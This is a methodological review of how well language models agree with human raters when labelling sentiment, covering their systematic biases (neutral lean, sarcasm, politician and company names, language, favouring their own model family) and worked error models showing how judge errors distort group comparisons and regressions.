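In *Hotter and Colder*, Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label about 800,000 comments on Icelandic blogs for sentiment and 24 other qualities. Volunteers then labelled samples of the comments. On sentiment, the kappa between the model and the human majority was about 0.6 (0.59 in the paper's text and 0.61 in its table). Alpha among the volunteers was also only a little above 0.6, so people found the comments hard to label too.

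The kappa for sympathy was only about 0.25. It is uncertain whether people could recognize sympathy much more reliably than the model. The paper's text reports an alpha of 0.83 between the volunteers, but its table gives 0.53, and only 63 of the comments in the sympathy sample had labels from two or more people.

The low kappa is still striking because the model had rated most of the comments in that sample as clearly sympathetic or clearly unsympathetic, so borderline cases can't be the main explanation. Friðriksdóttir and colleagues point to the Icelandic word for sympathy, "samúð", which people tend to use for condolences after a death. The volunteers may have applied a narrower definition of sympathy than the model did. If so, a clearer definition might have improved agreement, but a better model would not necessarily have done so.

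In Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media*, "sentiment" means a tweet's outlook on the market. GPT-5 labelled tweets in English, Spanish, Japanese and Turkish as optimistic or pessimistic about prices. Three research collaborators, who hadn't seen the model's labels, labelled 2,700 of the tweets. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of the three on 80% of these tweets, while pairs of collaborators agreed with each other on 67% to 71%.

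A fair comparison for GPT-5 is how often a fourth person would have agreed with the majority. If pairs of people agree 69% of the time, a fourth person would have agreed with the majority 69% to 75% of the time, depending on whether all the tweets were about equally hard or the disagreement was confined to a few that people could only guess at. GPT-5 therefore seems to have done slightly better than another collaborator would have. However, the task left out neutral tweets, which are usually the hardest to agree on.

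*LLM sentiment quantification reveals selective alignment with human course-evaluation raters* (2026) compared OpenAI models with two older types of language model, BERT and RoBERTa, on 1,000 comments from student course evaluations. Some models came close to the reliability of human raters with little or no additional training, but others were unreliable even after training.

Song lyrics seem harder. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) compared three people's and three models' ratings of individual lines, which leave out most of what a listener would use to interpret them. Correlations between people and models were lower than those between models, especially for valence. Gemini's and LLaMA's valence ratings, for example, correlated at 0.69. Yet the models' valence ratings of a given line were more spread out than people's. This can happen if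 the models rank the lines similarly but use different parts of the scale.

Agreement also falls when the task requires finer distinctions than positive or negative. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studied evaluative language in TED talks, dividing it into categories such as expressions of feeling and appreciation of things. Models agreed with a senior linguist's categories more than trainee linguists did, but neither group got beyond moderate agreement, which is too low to make the models' labels dependable.

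Individual ratings can be far apart even when the overall correlation is high. In *REGARD*, two model judges gave a text about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan an average valence of 0.90 on a scale of 0 to 1, while people gave it 0.43. The text used diplomatic language, and the human raters perceived ambivalence.

### High figures with a narrower meaning

For *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis* (2025), Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues had 33 people, most of them academics with doctorates, rate 25 sentences for sentiment from 1 to 5. Seven models, one of them with two different prompts, rated the same sentences. Alpha was 0.95 both among the people and among the models. The average rating was 3.19 for people and 3.22 for models, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bojić and colleagues conclude that language models can effectively replicate human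 analysis of sentiment.

That conclusion is probably right for these sentences, but the statistics don't establish it. Two groups can each agree internally and have the same average while disagreeing about which sentences are positive. Correlating the average human and model ratings for each sentence would have tested this. Bojić and colleagues also relied on averages when they said that GPT-3.5 performed better than GPT-4o. They based this on GPT-3.5's significantly higher ratings, although its average of 3.35 was the furthest from the human average. The researchers had also written or adapted the sentences to cover the whole scale, and one that begins "I hate everything about this product" leaves little to interpret.

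*The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how people and models judge literary style, reports even higher agreement. Human coders and language models identified the criteria mentioned in the reasons for each judgment and marked each mention as negative, neutral or positive. Weighted kappa between the human and model marks was 0.94 to 1.00. But this covers only mentions that the models and both human coders had found, and that the coders had marked the same way. It shows that models rarely misread a clear opinion once they and the coders have found it.

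Agreement is also high on single words and pictures. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, had GPT-4o rate each item 20 times and compared its average ratings with published human averages. Valence ratings correlated at r = 0.89 for a set of images and 0.90 for a list of English words, and arousal ratings at 0.81 and 0.79. Both sets of human ratings were public before GPT-4o existed, so the model could have learned some of them.

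The model's 20 ratings of each item also varied less than people's did. Ogg and colleagues called the repeated runs "participants", but running one model 20 times doesn't reproduce the differences between 20 people. The model's average rating may be close to the human average even when its ratings vary much too little.

### Comparing the results

| Study | Texts | Human standard | Statistic | Result |
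|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | 213 news headlines | Human ratings, 1–7 | Pearson's r, sentiment and four emotions | 0.59–0.77 |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | 501 generated sentences | Mean of ten people | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.96 |
| Jo and colleagues | 5,000 short film reviews | Ratings from 20 people | Spearman's rho | 0.87–0.95 |
| Messerschmidt and colleagues | 150,030 film-review extracts | Mean of three or more people | Kappa, three labels | 0.56 |
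| Friðriksdóttir and colleagues | 1,099 Icelandic blog comments | Majority of volunteers | Kappa, three labels | 0.59 or 0.61 |
| Mahrous and Di Pietro | 2,700 market tweets | Majority of three people | Raw agreement, two labels | 0.80 |
| *LLM sentiment quantification reveals selective alignment with human course-evaluation raters* | 1,000 course comments | Human raters | Inter-rater reliability | Near human for some models only |
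| Bojić and colleagues | 25 written or adapted sentences | 33 people | Difference in average rating, 1–5 | 0.03 |
| *The human-authorship halo* | Reasons for literary judgments | Two coders who agreed | Weighted kappa | 0.94–1.00 |
| Ogg and colleagues | Images and single words | Published averages | Pearson's r | 0.89 and 0.90 |

These studies can't be reliably ranked by the last column, because it reports different statistics. Much of the gap between a kappa of 0.6 and an alpha of 0.96 comes from the choice of statistic. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.96 with the panel's, both sets are normally distributed, and a researcher divides each set into three equal groups called negative, neutral and positive. The labels would match on about 84% of texts, and kappa would be only 0.75, because many texts lie close to a cut-off, where a small error can change the label.

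The same calculation in reverse converts kappas to correlations, so the studies can be roughly compared. The kappas of 0.56 to 0.61 for film-review extracts and Icelandic comments correspond to an r of about 0.87 to 0.90, which overlaps with Jo and colleagues' results for film reviews. Kappas based on different numbers of labels aren't comparable. Half of GPT-5's labels for the market tweets were positive, so its 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60, but with two equal groups this corresponds to an r of only about 0.81.

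The remaining differences are harder to adjust for. The panels differ in size, the texts differ in their range of sentiment, and most of the studies don't report the standard deviation needed to adjust for range. The models also differ in age. GPT-4o mini, used for the Icelandic comments, was a small model from 2024, and a current one might do better. But GPT-4's poorer results on neutral tweets show that newer models don't always agree more closely with people.

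### Where judges can replace raters

The case for replacing human raters with language models is strongest when a study measures the average sentiment of many short, explicit English texts. On Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentences, two judge designs differed in bias by 0.09 points on average and by 0.43 at most. A full-point difference between two groups of similar texts would therefore be unlikely to depend on the choice of judge, though a difference of 0.1 points might.

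A judge can also reasonably substitute for one more crowdworker when each text would otherwise get a single human label. GPT-5's results on market tweets support this, as do the 2026 models' errors, which were smaller than an individual rater's. These results don't justify replacing the whole panel, because then nobody would notice if the judge was rating something other than what was intended, as may have happened with sympathy in Icelandic.

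The evidence is much weaker for studies that report the share of texts that are positive, neutral or negative. Models and human raters disagreed substantially about what counts as neutral in both the film-review extracts and the tweets that Rathje and colleagues studied, and for the extracts this changed the overall balance of opinion. Researchers should either have people label some of the study's own texts or report average scores instead of shares.

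Replacing human raters is also hard to justify in languages with little online text. Rathje and colleagues tested African languages, but on models that are now old. Jo and colleagues and Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 2026 models on sentiment, but only in English. Strong results in English can't substitute for tests in these other languages. In 2024, the best GPT model had an F1 score of 0.69 on English tweets and 0.45 on tweets in Tsonga, a language of southern Africa with about seven million speakers.

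Using model ratings to make decisions about individual texts requires more caution than using them for averages, because an error of 0.37 points can put a single complaint on the wrong side of a cut-off. Repeated ratings from a model also vary too little to replace a human panel in studies of how differently people react to the same text.

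## Systematic errors of sentiment judges

A judge makes systematic errors, which *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* defines as consistent, predictable departures from what the researcher meant to measure. It also makes random errors, which vary unpredictably from text to text. Averaging over many texts removes most of the random error but none of the systematic error. A judge's average was typically only 0.07 points off on Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentences, but a judge with an average that accurate can still make large errors on particular kinds of text, such as sarcastic posts or sentences about an unpopular politician.

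### Leaning positive, negative or neutral

In an early test, GPT-4 rated interviews about school policy more positively than human coders did. Liu and Sun (2023), in *From Voices to Validity*, compared its labels with those of researchers who had coded 24 interviews with teachers, officials and campaigners in Washington State. Of the 555 passages that the coders labelled negative, GPT-4 labelled 322 negative, 162 neutral and 71 positive. The published counts omit 235 of the 512 passages that the coders labelled neutral. Assuming that GPT-4 labelled all 235 positive reproduces the reported agreement of 58% and kappa of 0.38. On that assumption, it labelled 42% of all passages positive, compared with the coders' 18%.

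Later tests found biases in other directions. GPT-4o rated Messerschmidt and colleagues' film reviews more harshly than crowdworkers did. *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs* (2026) tested GaMS3-12B-Instruct, a 12-billion-parameter model, on 371 mentions of particular targets. Human annotators marked 44 mentions as negative and 40 as positive, while the model's published precision and recall imply that it marked about 94 as negative and 30 as positive.

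Models can also lean in different directions on the same texts. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, compared four models' labels with human labels for 500 Bengali social media comments:

| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 90 | 316 | 94 |
| Claude | 231 | 173 | 96 |
| ChatGPT | 23 | 446 | 31 |
| Gemini | 29 | 460 | 11 |
| Grok | 19 | 470 | 11 |

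The four models labeled 76 comments negative on average, not far from the human count of 90, but each model's own count was off by more than 60. The instructions said to choose "neutral" when the sentiment was unclear, which probably led three of the models to overuse that label. But the human annotators had the same instructions, and Claude used "neutral" much less than they did.

A bias toward neutral labels also appeared in medical notes. In *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (2025), a physician and a colleague checked a Mistral model's labels for 90 sentences. The published rates imply that the model labeled half of the positive sentences neutral. The researchers then sensibly used only its negative labels, although the model had also labeled nearly a third of the negative sentences neutral.

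Researchers can miss a judge's bias toward neutral ratings when most of their texts are close to neutral. In the fiction studied in *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (2026), 84.1% of human ratings fell between 4 and 6, around the neutral midpoint. A program that rated every passage neutral had a lower mean absolute error than any of the models. Calculating the error separately for the non-neutral passages reveals such a program's bias.

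*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) reports opposite errors among three small models that labelled English tweets. On hate speech, Mistral missed 5% of the hateful tweets but wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless ones. Zephyr missed 32% and wrongly flagged 24%. Zephyr's two kinds of error cancelled out, so it estimated that 43.0% of the tweets were hateful, the same as the human figure. Mistral's estimate was 75.2%. On offensive language, Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 3% of the others.

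The three models did share a bias on tweets about abortion. Human annotators labelled 67.5% of these tweets as opposed to abortion, but the models' estimates ranged from 28% to 44% because they labelled too many tweets as taking no side. Kotte tried three other prompts, including one that emphasized safety and one that allowed brief reasoning. None corrected the errors across all three models, though reasoning raised Mistral's estimate from 44% to 54%. The labels record stance rather than sentiment, and the models had only seven billion parameters each, so the size of the errors may not carry over to current sentiment judges. Still, the results show why a researcher can't assume that a new model will have the same bias as the old one.

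One likely cause is that models apply definitions they learned in training. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, tested nine models on five toxicity datasets, each with its own definition of toxicity. Models labelled more accurately when their own description of toxicity was closer to the dataset's definition. Better prompts corrected only 34.8% of their initial errors. A model with a stricter threshold for "positive" than the panel might likewise keep leaning negative under most prompts. However, the models changed their labels when given broader or narrower definitions, so stating where "neutral" ends may help.

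### Sarcasm, mixed feelings and flat descriptions

Sarcasm usually expresses a complaint in positive words, so a judge that misses it will score the post too high. Suppose 5% of posts are sarcastic complaints that deserve a 2, and a judge takes half of them literally and gives them a 6. Its average score across all posts will be 0.1 points too high.

The four models that labelled the Bengali comments missed about 75% of the sarcastic ones on average. People had marked 35 comments as sarcastic, while Gemini marked 2, Grok 7, ChatGPT 12 and Claude 33, though Claude's 33 were not necessarily among the 35 that people marked. Results are better in English, where Kotte's small models distinguished ironic tweets from others with F1 scores of 0.62 to 0.80. Larger models can probably do better.

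Both studies tested whether models could detect sarcasm or irony when prompted to look for it. A judge prompted only for sentiment might score a sarcastic post correctly without detecting the sarcasm, or detect it and still score the post too high. A more useful test would compare the judge's signed bias on sarcastic and literal posts.

Mixed feelings caused a different problem in Liu and Sun's interviews. One educator liked the idea of common learning standards but said they were too "fuzzy" to deliver a fairer curriculum in practice. The coders labelled the passage negative because it ended with a policy that wasn't working. GPT-4 identified both the praise and the criticism but no clear lean either way, so it labelled the passage neutral. Such passages were common in discussions of programs, funding and accountability, where people often supported a policy's aims but complained about its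 results. Prompting GPT-4 to judge how satisfied the speaker was with the results might have removed some of this disagreement.

Model judges and human coders can also disagree about facts stated in a flat tone. A statement that a school has no counsellor contains no emotional language, but a coder looking for problems in the school system may well call it negative. Conversely, GPT-4 gave a positive label to an interviewee's description of using data systems to "make better decisions for student learning", while the coders considered it a neutral job description. Liu and Sun point out that the coders brought their own views of education to the task, whereas GPT-4 rated each paragraph separately. Some of GPT-4's apparent positive bias may therefore reflect what the coders knew or assumed about the subject.

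Implicit sentiment may also be missing from a study's data. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to extract sentiment towards topics in political news, and cautions that the model probably missed contextual cues that a human reader would notice. The researchers had no human ratings to measure how much was lost. Some evidence suggests that models usually detect evaluative text. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, models were nearly as good as humans at identifying evaluative sentences from TED talks, though classifying the type of evaluation was much harder.

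### Names of politicians, companies and countries

A model's training data may include thousands of articles about a politician named in a sentence it rates. Researchers can test whether this affects the score by changing only the name.

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles. They left out sentences that a new name would make false or ungrammatical. Seven models then labelled the sentiment towards the politician in six languages. For each sentence, Elbouanani and colleagues measured how much the labels varied with the name, using entropy:

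entropy = −(sum of p × log p)

Here p is the share of names that received a given label. Entropy is 0 if every name receives the same label, and about 0.47 (with base-2 logarithms) if 90% receive "positive" and 10% receive "neutral". The average entropy was above 0 for all 42 combinations of model and language.

The models rated a sentence more positively when it named a politician from the left, centre-left or centre, and more negatively when it named one from the right or far right. Larger models were more accurate but also more biased. Llama 3 70B, for example, had a stronger political lean than Llama 3 8B.

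Elbouanani and colleagues then replaced each politician with a fictional person of the same gender, birth year and country. Most of the political differences disappeared and accuracy rose slightly in most cases, which is good evidence that the models were reacting to what they had learned about the real politicians. Small differences remained, with women's names scoring slightly higher than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names scoring lower. The study did not compare these shifts with human readers' reactions to the same name changes. People also have opinions about politicians, so a panel of human raters might have shown a similar or larger bias.

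Company names can have a similar effect. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares, then repeated the test with the company's name and products replaced by "Blahblahblah". They simulated buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. For headlines from before the end of the model's training data, the anonymous versions produced higher returns, even though GPT-3.5 might have known what happened next to the companies named in the originals.

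Glasserman and Lin concluded that the model's general knowledge of a company had distracted it from the headline's content. The effect was larger for big companies, presumably because the model had more information about them. For headlines from after the training period, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though it was borderline for larger companies. Much of the distraction may therefore have come from information about how companies fared later.

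A model can also look better than it is when its training data includes the outcomes it is asked to predict. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tested a model's predictions of share returns from headlines and found that they were more accurate where the training data was more likely to include the outcome. Neither study compared the scores with human ratings, so they can't show how far a company's name moved a score from the one a reader would have given.

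In *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024) measured how naming a company changes the sentiment scores that models give. Seven models rated about 10,000 passages from Japanese companies' financial results from 1 to 5, once with the company's name in the prompt and once without. Adding the name raised 13% of GPT-4o's scores and lowered 5%. It raised 3% of Claude 3 Haiku's scores and lowered 16%. Among the six models that nearly always gave a valid answer, the share of scores that changed ranged from 12% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 33% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

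Some of these changes may have come from the altered wording of the prompt, since a small edit can move a borderline passage's score from 3 to 4. But the changes were also related to the companies' characteristics, which is stronger evidence of bias towards particular companies. The companies whose scores GPT-4o raised had better recent share-price growth than those whose scores it lowered, while GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the opposite pattern.

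A name can affect a model's accuracy as well as bias its judgement. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested politicians, countries and companies on several tasks, including sentiment classification. Models were less accurate for names they were biased towards or against, and for countries in the poorest quarter by GDP.

Comparing models with human raters can't reveal a bias that both share. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) studied recordings of actors, not written text. People rated women's recordings as more emotionally intense than men's under the same conditions, and the models made the difference even larger. The women may have performed more intensely. But if people exaggerated the difference, comparing the models' ratings with theirs would show only how much further the models exaggerated it.

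### Language and dialect

Models usually have less training text in languages other than English, which probably makes them less accurate in those languages. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* reports consistently higher F1 scores in English than in Russian or Chinese. The Bengali results also look poor, but without results for the same comments in English, it is unclear how much of the error came from the language and how much from the slang and ambiguity of social media.

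Lower accuracy doesn't always mean stronger political bias. The bias that Elbouanani and colleagues measured was weaker in Russian, Arabic and Chinese than in English, French and Spanish. An exception was Aya-Expanse-32B, the only one of their models built specifically for multilingual use, which had a clear bias in Arabic too. Its developers relied heavily on training data translated from languages such as English, which may have carried the bias into Arabic. Researchers who choose a multilingual model for its accuracy still need to test it for bias in the language they are studying.

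A word's translation may also cover a different range of meanings, as with the Icelandic word for sympathy in Friðriksdóttir and colleagues' study. The model and local readers may therefore apply different definitions even when the prompt is translated accurately.

Direct evidence on dialect seems scarce. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* lists worse performance on particular linguistic styles as an example of systematic error. A judge could easily mislabel friendly swearing as hostile. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) is somewhat reassuring on the related question of demographic bias. It compared three models' labels on four datasets with those of annotators from different demographic groups. Disagreement among annotators about a text predicted the models' agreement with them better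 than the annotators' demographics did.

That study concerned the people who rated the texts, so it can't rule out errors that depend on who wrote them. To test for those errors, researchers could write the same messages in a dialect and in the standard language, have dialect speakers rate both, and check whether the judge's signed bias differs between the two versions.

### Text from the judge's own model family

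A judge may also overrate text that it wrote itself, or that a related model wrote. A high average score for its own text doesn't prove this, because the text may really be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore compared each judge's scores with human ratings of the same answers. In simplified form, their model is:

judge's score = constant + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a related model wrote it)

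The coefficient β measures how closely the judge's scores follow human ratings, γ is the bonus it gives its own answers, and λ is the bonus it gives answers from related models. In one simulated example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.4 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

Nine models answered 596 prompts. The same nine models then rated the answers for qualities such as completeness and helpfulness, as did three people per answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured answers from related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards their own answers, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

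Noise in the human ratings may explain part of this pattern. Alpha between the raters averaged only 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. When a measure of quality is noisy, a regression adjusts too little for real differences in quality, so strong models appear to favour their own answers and weak models appear to underrate theirs. That fits GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, but it doesn't easily explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, also favoured its own answers.

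*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) identified one way favouritism can arise. When a judge grades factual answers, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Models from the same company as the judge tend to share more of its mistakes, so they benefit more.

A newer test found a smaller and less certain difference. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, GPT-5 and human raters scored work people had produced with help from GPT or Claude models. On a five-point scale, GPT-5's scores averaged 0.33 points higher than the human raters' for GPT-assisted work and 0.15 points higher for Claude-assisted work. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the human raters agreed only weakly with one another. Because GPT-5 was the only model judge, the study can't distinguish a preference for its own model family from a preference for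 GPT-style text that other companies' models might share.

Both of these studies measured quality, and a direct test on sentiment still seems to be missing. A similar bias in sentiment ratings is plausible. A model that writes "I'd be delighted to help" to sound warm may also rate that phrase as very warm, while people dismiss it as a stock phrase. A test would need judges from at least two model families, texts from each family, and human ratings of all the texts. If judges favor their own family, each judge's signed bias on its own family's texts would be larger than the other judge's on the same texts.

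### Shared errors among judges

Researchers sometimes use several judges and treat their agreement as a sign that the scores are right. This works well if the judges make independent mistakes. Suppose three judges each choose between two labels and are right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will all be right on 51.2% of texts and all be wrong on 0.8%, so only about 1.5% of their unanimous labels will be wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, 20% of their unanimous labels will be wrong.

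The errors of real judges are partly correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the more accurate frontier models, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, the difference was statistically significant only if the researchers ignored the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member, even though its judges came from seven model families.

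The judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* decided whether one sentence followed from another, so the exact figures may differ for sentiment. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentiment judges also seem to share some errors.

The correlation between errors can also understate the problem, because it doesn't measure any bias that all the judges share. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), every judge rated the helpfulness of responses about 0.4 points higher than people did on a five-point scale. Averaging the judges would have left that bias intact. For informativeness, Claude's scores were 0.10 points too low and GPT-4o's were 0.46 points too high, so averaging those two would have removed some of the error.

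Judges can also agree because they give the same default answer. On a larger shared sample of Bengali comments, the four models almost always agreed that a comment was not sarcastic, but they never unanimously labeled one sarcastic. Their kappa was about zero, which means their agreement was no better than chance.

Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, since at least one of them must be wrong. Claude labeled 231 comments negative and Grok labeled only 19, so a researcher could have noticed a problem before collecting any human ratings. A researcher who used only Gemini and Grok would have found their neutral counts, 460 and 470, reassuringly close, even though people considered only 316 of the comments neutral.

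## How judge errors inflate, hide or reverse a finding

Many studies that use a sentiment judge compare groups of texts, so the judge's errors matter to the extent that they change the difference between groups. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a hotel's reviews became warmer after a renovation. If the judge scores every review half a point too high, the difference between the earlier and later reviews is still correct, but even a much smaller error makes it wrong if it raises only the later scores.

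### An error model for two groups

A simple equation separates these errors:

J = a + bH + cT + e

J is the judge's score for a review, and H is the human score. T is the condition, here 0 for reviews from before the renovation and 1 for later ones. The constant a is the same offset for every review, and b is how much the judge's score rises when the human score rises by one point. The differential error, c, is the extra amount the judge gives to a later review that people would rate the same as an earlier one. The random error, e, averages zero in both groups.

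Let τ be the true effect, meaning the difference between the two groups' average human scores. The judge's average for the later reviews minus its average for the earlier ones is:

estimated effect = bτ + c

The offset a cancels because it is in both averages. Compression (b below 1) shrinks the effect. Random error doesn't shift the estimate on average but makes it less precise. The full differential error is added to the estimate, so it can change the result in either direction by any amount.

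Suppose the later reviews are truly 0.2 points warmer on a seven-point scale, and b is 0.9. Human scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 within each group, random errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the groups are the same size.

| Differential error (c) | Estimated effect (true effect 0.20) | Judge's correlation with humans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.971 | Slightly too small |
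| 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.970 | Inflated by 65% |
| −0.18 | 0 | 0.969 | Hidden |
| −0.30 | −0.12 | 0.967 | Reversed |

A paper would report a correlation of 0.97 in all four cases, because c adds little to the variation in the scores. Within each group, the judge's scores have a variance of 0.9² × 1.8² + 0.4², or 2.78. A gap between the means of two equal-sized groups adds a quarter of its square to the variance, so the estimated effect of 0.33 adds only 0.03, for a total of 2.81. The covariance with the human scores is 0.9 × 1.8² + 0.2 × 0.33 ÷ 4, or 2.93, and the human variance is 3.25. The correlation is 2.93 ÷ √(3.25 × 2.81), or 0.97. If c were a full point, five times the true effect, the correlation would still be 0.93.

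Calculating the correlation separately for each group wouldn't help. It would be 0.971 in both groups whatever the value of c.

The judge's overall signed bias may not reveal the problem either. Suppose the average human scores are 4.0 before the renovation and 4.2 after it, c is 0.15 and a is 0.335. The judge's averages are then 3.935 and 4.265, which are 0.065 points too low before the renovation and 0.065 too high after it. Its bias over all the reviews is zero, but the estimated effect is 0.33 instead of 0.2. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which concerns language models that stand in for people in behavioral research, gives the general rule. If a model scores one group δ/2 too high and an equal-sized group δ/2 too low, its average error is zero and the estimated difference is wrong by δ.

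Random error and compression do much less damage here. With 1,000 reviews in each group and no differential error, the expected effect would be 2.41 standard errors from zero using the judge's scores and 2.48 using human scores. About 6% more reviews would make up the difference. If the researcher reports the effect in standard deviations, most of the compression cancels because the judge's scores are also less spread out, and the effect is 3% too small instead of 10%.

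Collecting more reviews doesn't reduce differential error. With 10,000 reviews in each group and c at −0.30, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.17 to −0.07, and the researcher would confidently conclude that the renovation had made reviews colder.

Differential errors of this size are plausible. In the earlier example, missed sarcasm made a judge's average score 0.1 points too high, so c would be 0.1 if only one group contained sarcastic posts. Whether such an error matters depends on the size of the true effect. If the true effect were one point, a c of 0.15 would give an estimate of 1.05, because compression and differential error would nearly cancel.

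### Positive and negative labels

For labels, the errors that matter are missed positives and false positives. A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly positive texts that it labels positive, and its specificity is the share of truly negative texts that it labels negative. If π is the true share of positive texts, the share that the judge reports is:

reported share = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

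When both rates are the same in the two groups, subtracting one reported share from the other gives:

reported difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the multiplier is 0.8. If 50% of the earlier reviews and 60% of the later ones are positive, the judge reports 50% and 58%. The multiplier works like b in the equation for scores. It is 0 for a judge that guesses, because its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.

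Real multipliers can be lower. On Messerschmidt and colleagues' film-review extracts, GPT-4o had a sensitivity to positive reviews of 0.64 and a specificity of about 0.96, which gives a multiplier of about 0.6. If the human labels were right and the error rates were equal in both groups, a ten-point difference in the share of positive reviews would appear as about six points.

If the error rates differ, the judge can report a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose half the texts in each group are positive and specificity is 0.9 throughout, but sensitivity is 0.9 in the first group and 0.8 in the second. The reported shares are:

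- First group: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50%
- Second group: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 45%

With 1,000 texts in each group, this false gap of five points would typically be statistically significant (p of about 0.03), even though the judge labels 87.5% of all texts correctly. The same errors could also hide a real difference. If 57% of the second group were positive, the judge would label 50% of each group positive.

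A judge's sensitivity can differ between groups even when its scores are equally accurate in both, because texts near the cut-off are the easiest to mislabel. If one hotel's positive reviews are mostly mild and another's are mostly ecstatic, the judge will miss more of the first hotel's.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated the effects of judge errors with 10,000 invented patients. The simulated study used labels recording whether each patient's notes mentioned a bad reaction to test whether a new antibiotic made reactions more likely. The true effect was a coefficient of 1.0 in a logistic regression, a method for modelling yes-or-no outcomes.

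| Simulated judge | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true effect 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors on 15% of records | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% of others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% of others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate judges produced larger errors in the estimate, in opposite directions. Accuracy gives a researcher no reason to prefer either, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. Yang and Wang chose the error rates to show that such errors can occur, so the simulation does not estimate how often they do.

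### When sentiment is the explanatory variable

In all these examples, sentiment is the outcome. Researchers also use sentiment to explain other outcomes, for example when they test whether warmer reviews lead to more bookings. Random error in the judge's scores then reduces precision and also flattens the line relating sentiment to bookings, because it spreads out the scores without adding information about bookings. Statisticians call this flattening attenuation.

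Suppose each extra point of human-rated sentiment goes with β more bookings. If the judge's errors are unrelated to bookings, a regression on its scores estimates:

estimated coefficient = β × b × σ² ÷ (b² × σ² + σ_e²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the human scores and σ_e is that of the random errors. Without compression (b = 1), and with σ = 1.8 and σ_e = 0.4 as before, the estimate is 95% of β. With the same judge, the estimate falls to 50% of β on mild reviews, if their human scores have a σ of only 0.4.

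Compression raises the coefficient per point this time, the opposite of its effect before. If the judge's scores rise by only 0.9 when human scores rise by 1, each point on the judge's scale represents more than a point of human sentiment. With b at 0.9 and the wider range of reviews, the estimate is 105% of β, which is almost right because two errors nearly cancel.

Control variables can make attenuation worse. Suppose the researcher also controls for the star rating, which correlates 0.9 with human-rated sentiment. This leaves only the 19% of the variance in sentiment that star ratings don't explain, while the random error stays the same size. Without compression, the estimate falls from 95% to 79% of β. Some of the missing effect also shows up in the star rating's coefficient, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the wording of a review matters less than its stars.

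*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* illustrates the difference between random and systematic error with simulated data on students' performance and how specific their goals were. Systematic error in the goal scores left the slope essentially unchanged at 0.49. The slope stays the same when every score is off by the same amount, but errors that depend on the outcome can change it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that errors related to the other variables in a study can bias a coefficient in any direction and even reverse its sign. Such errors can arise when a judge's headline scores reflect what it has learned about later share prices.

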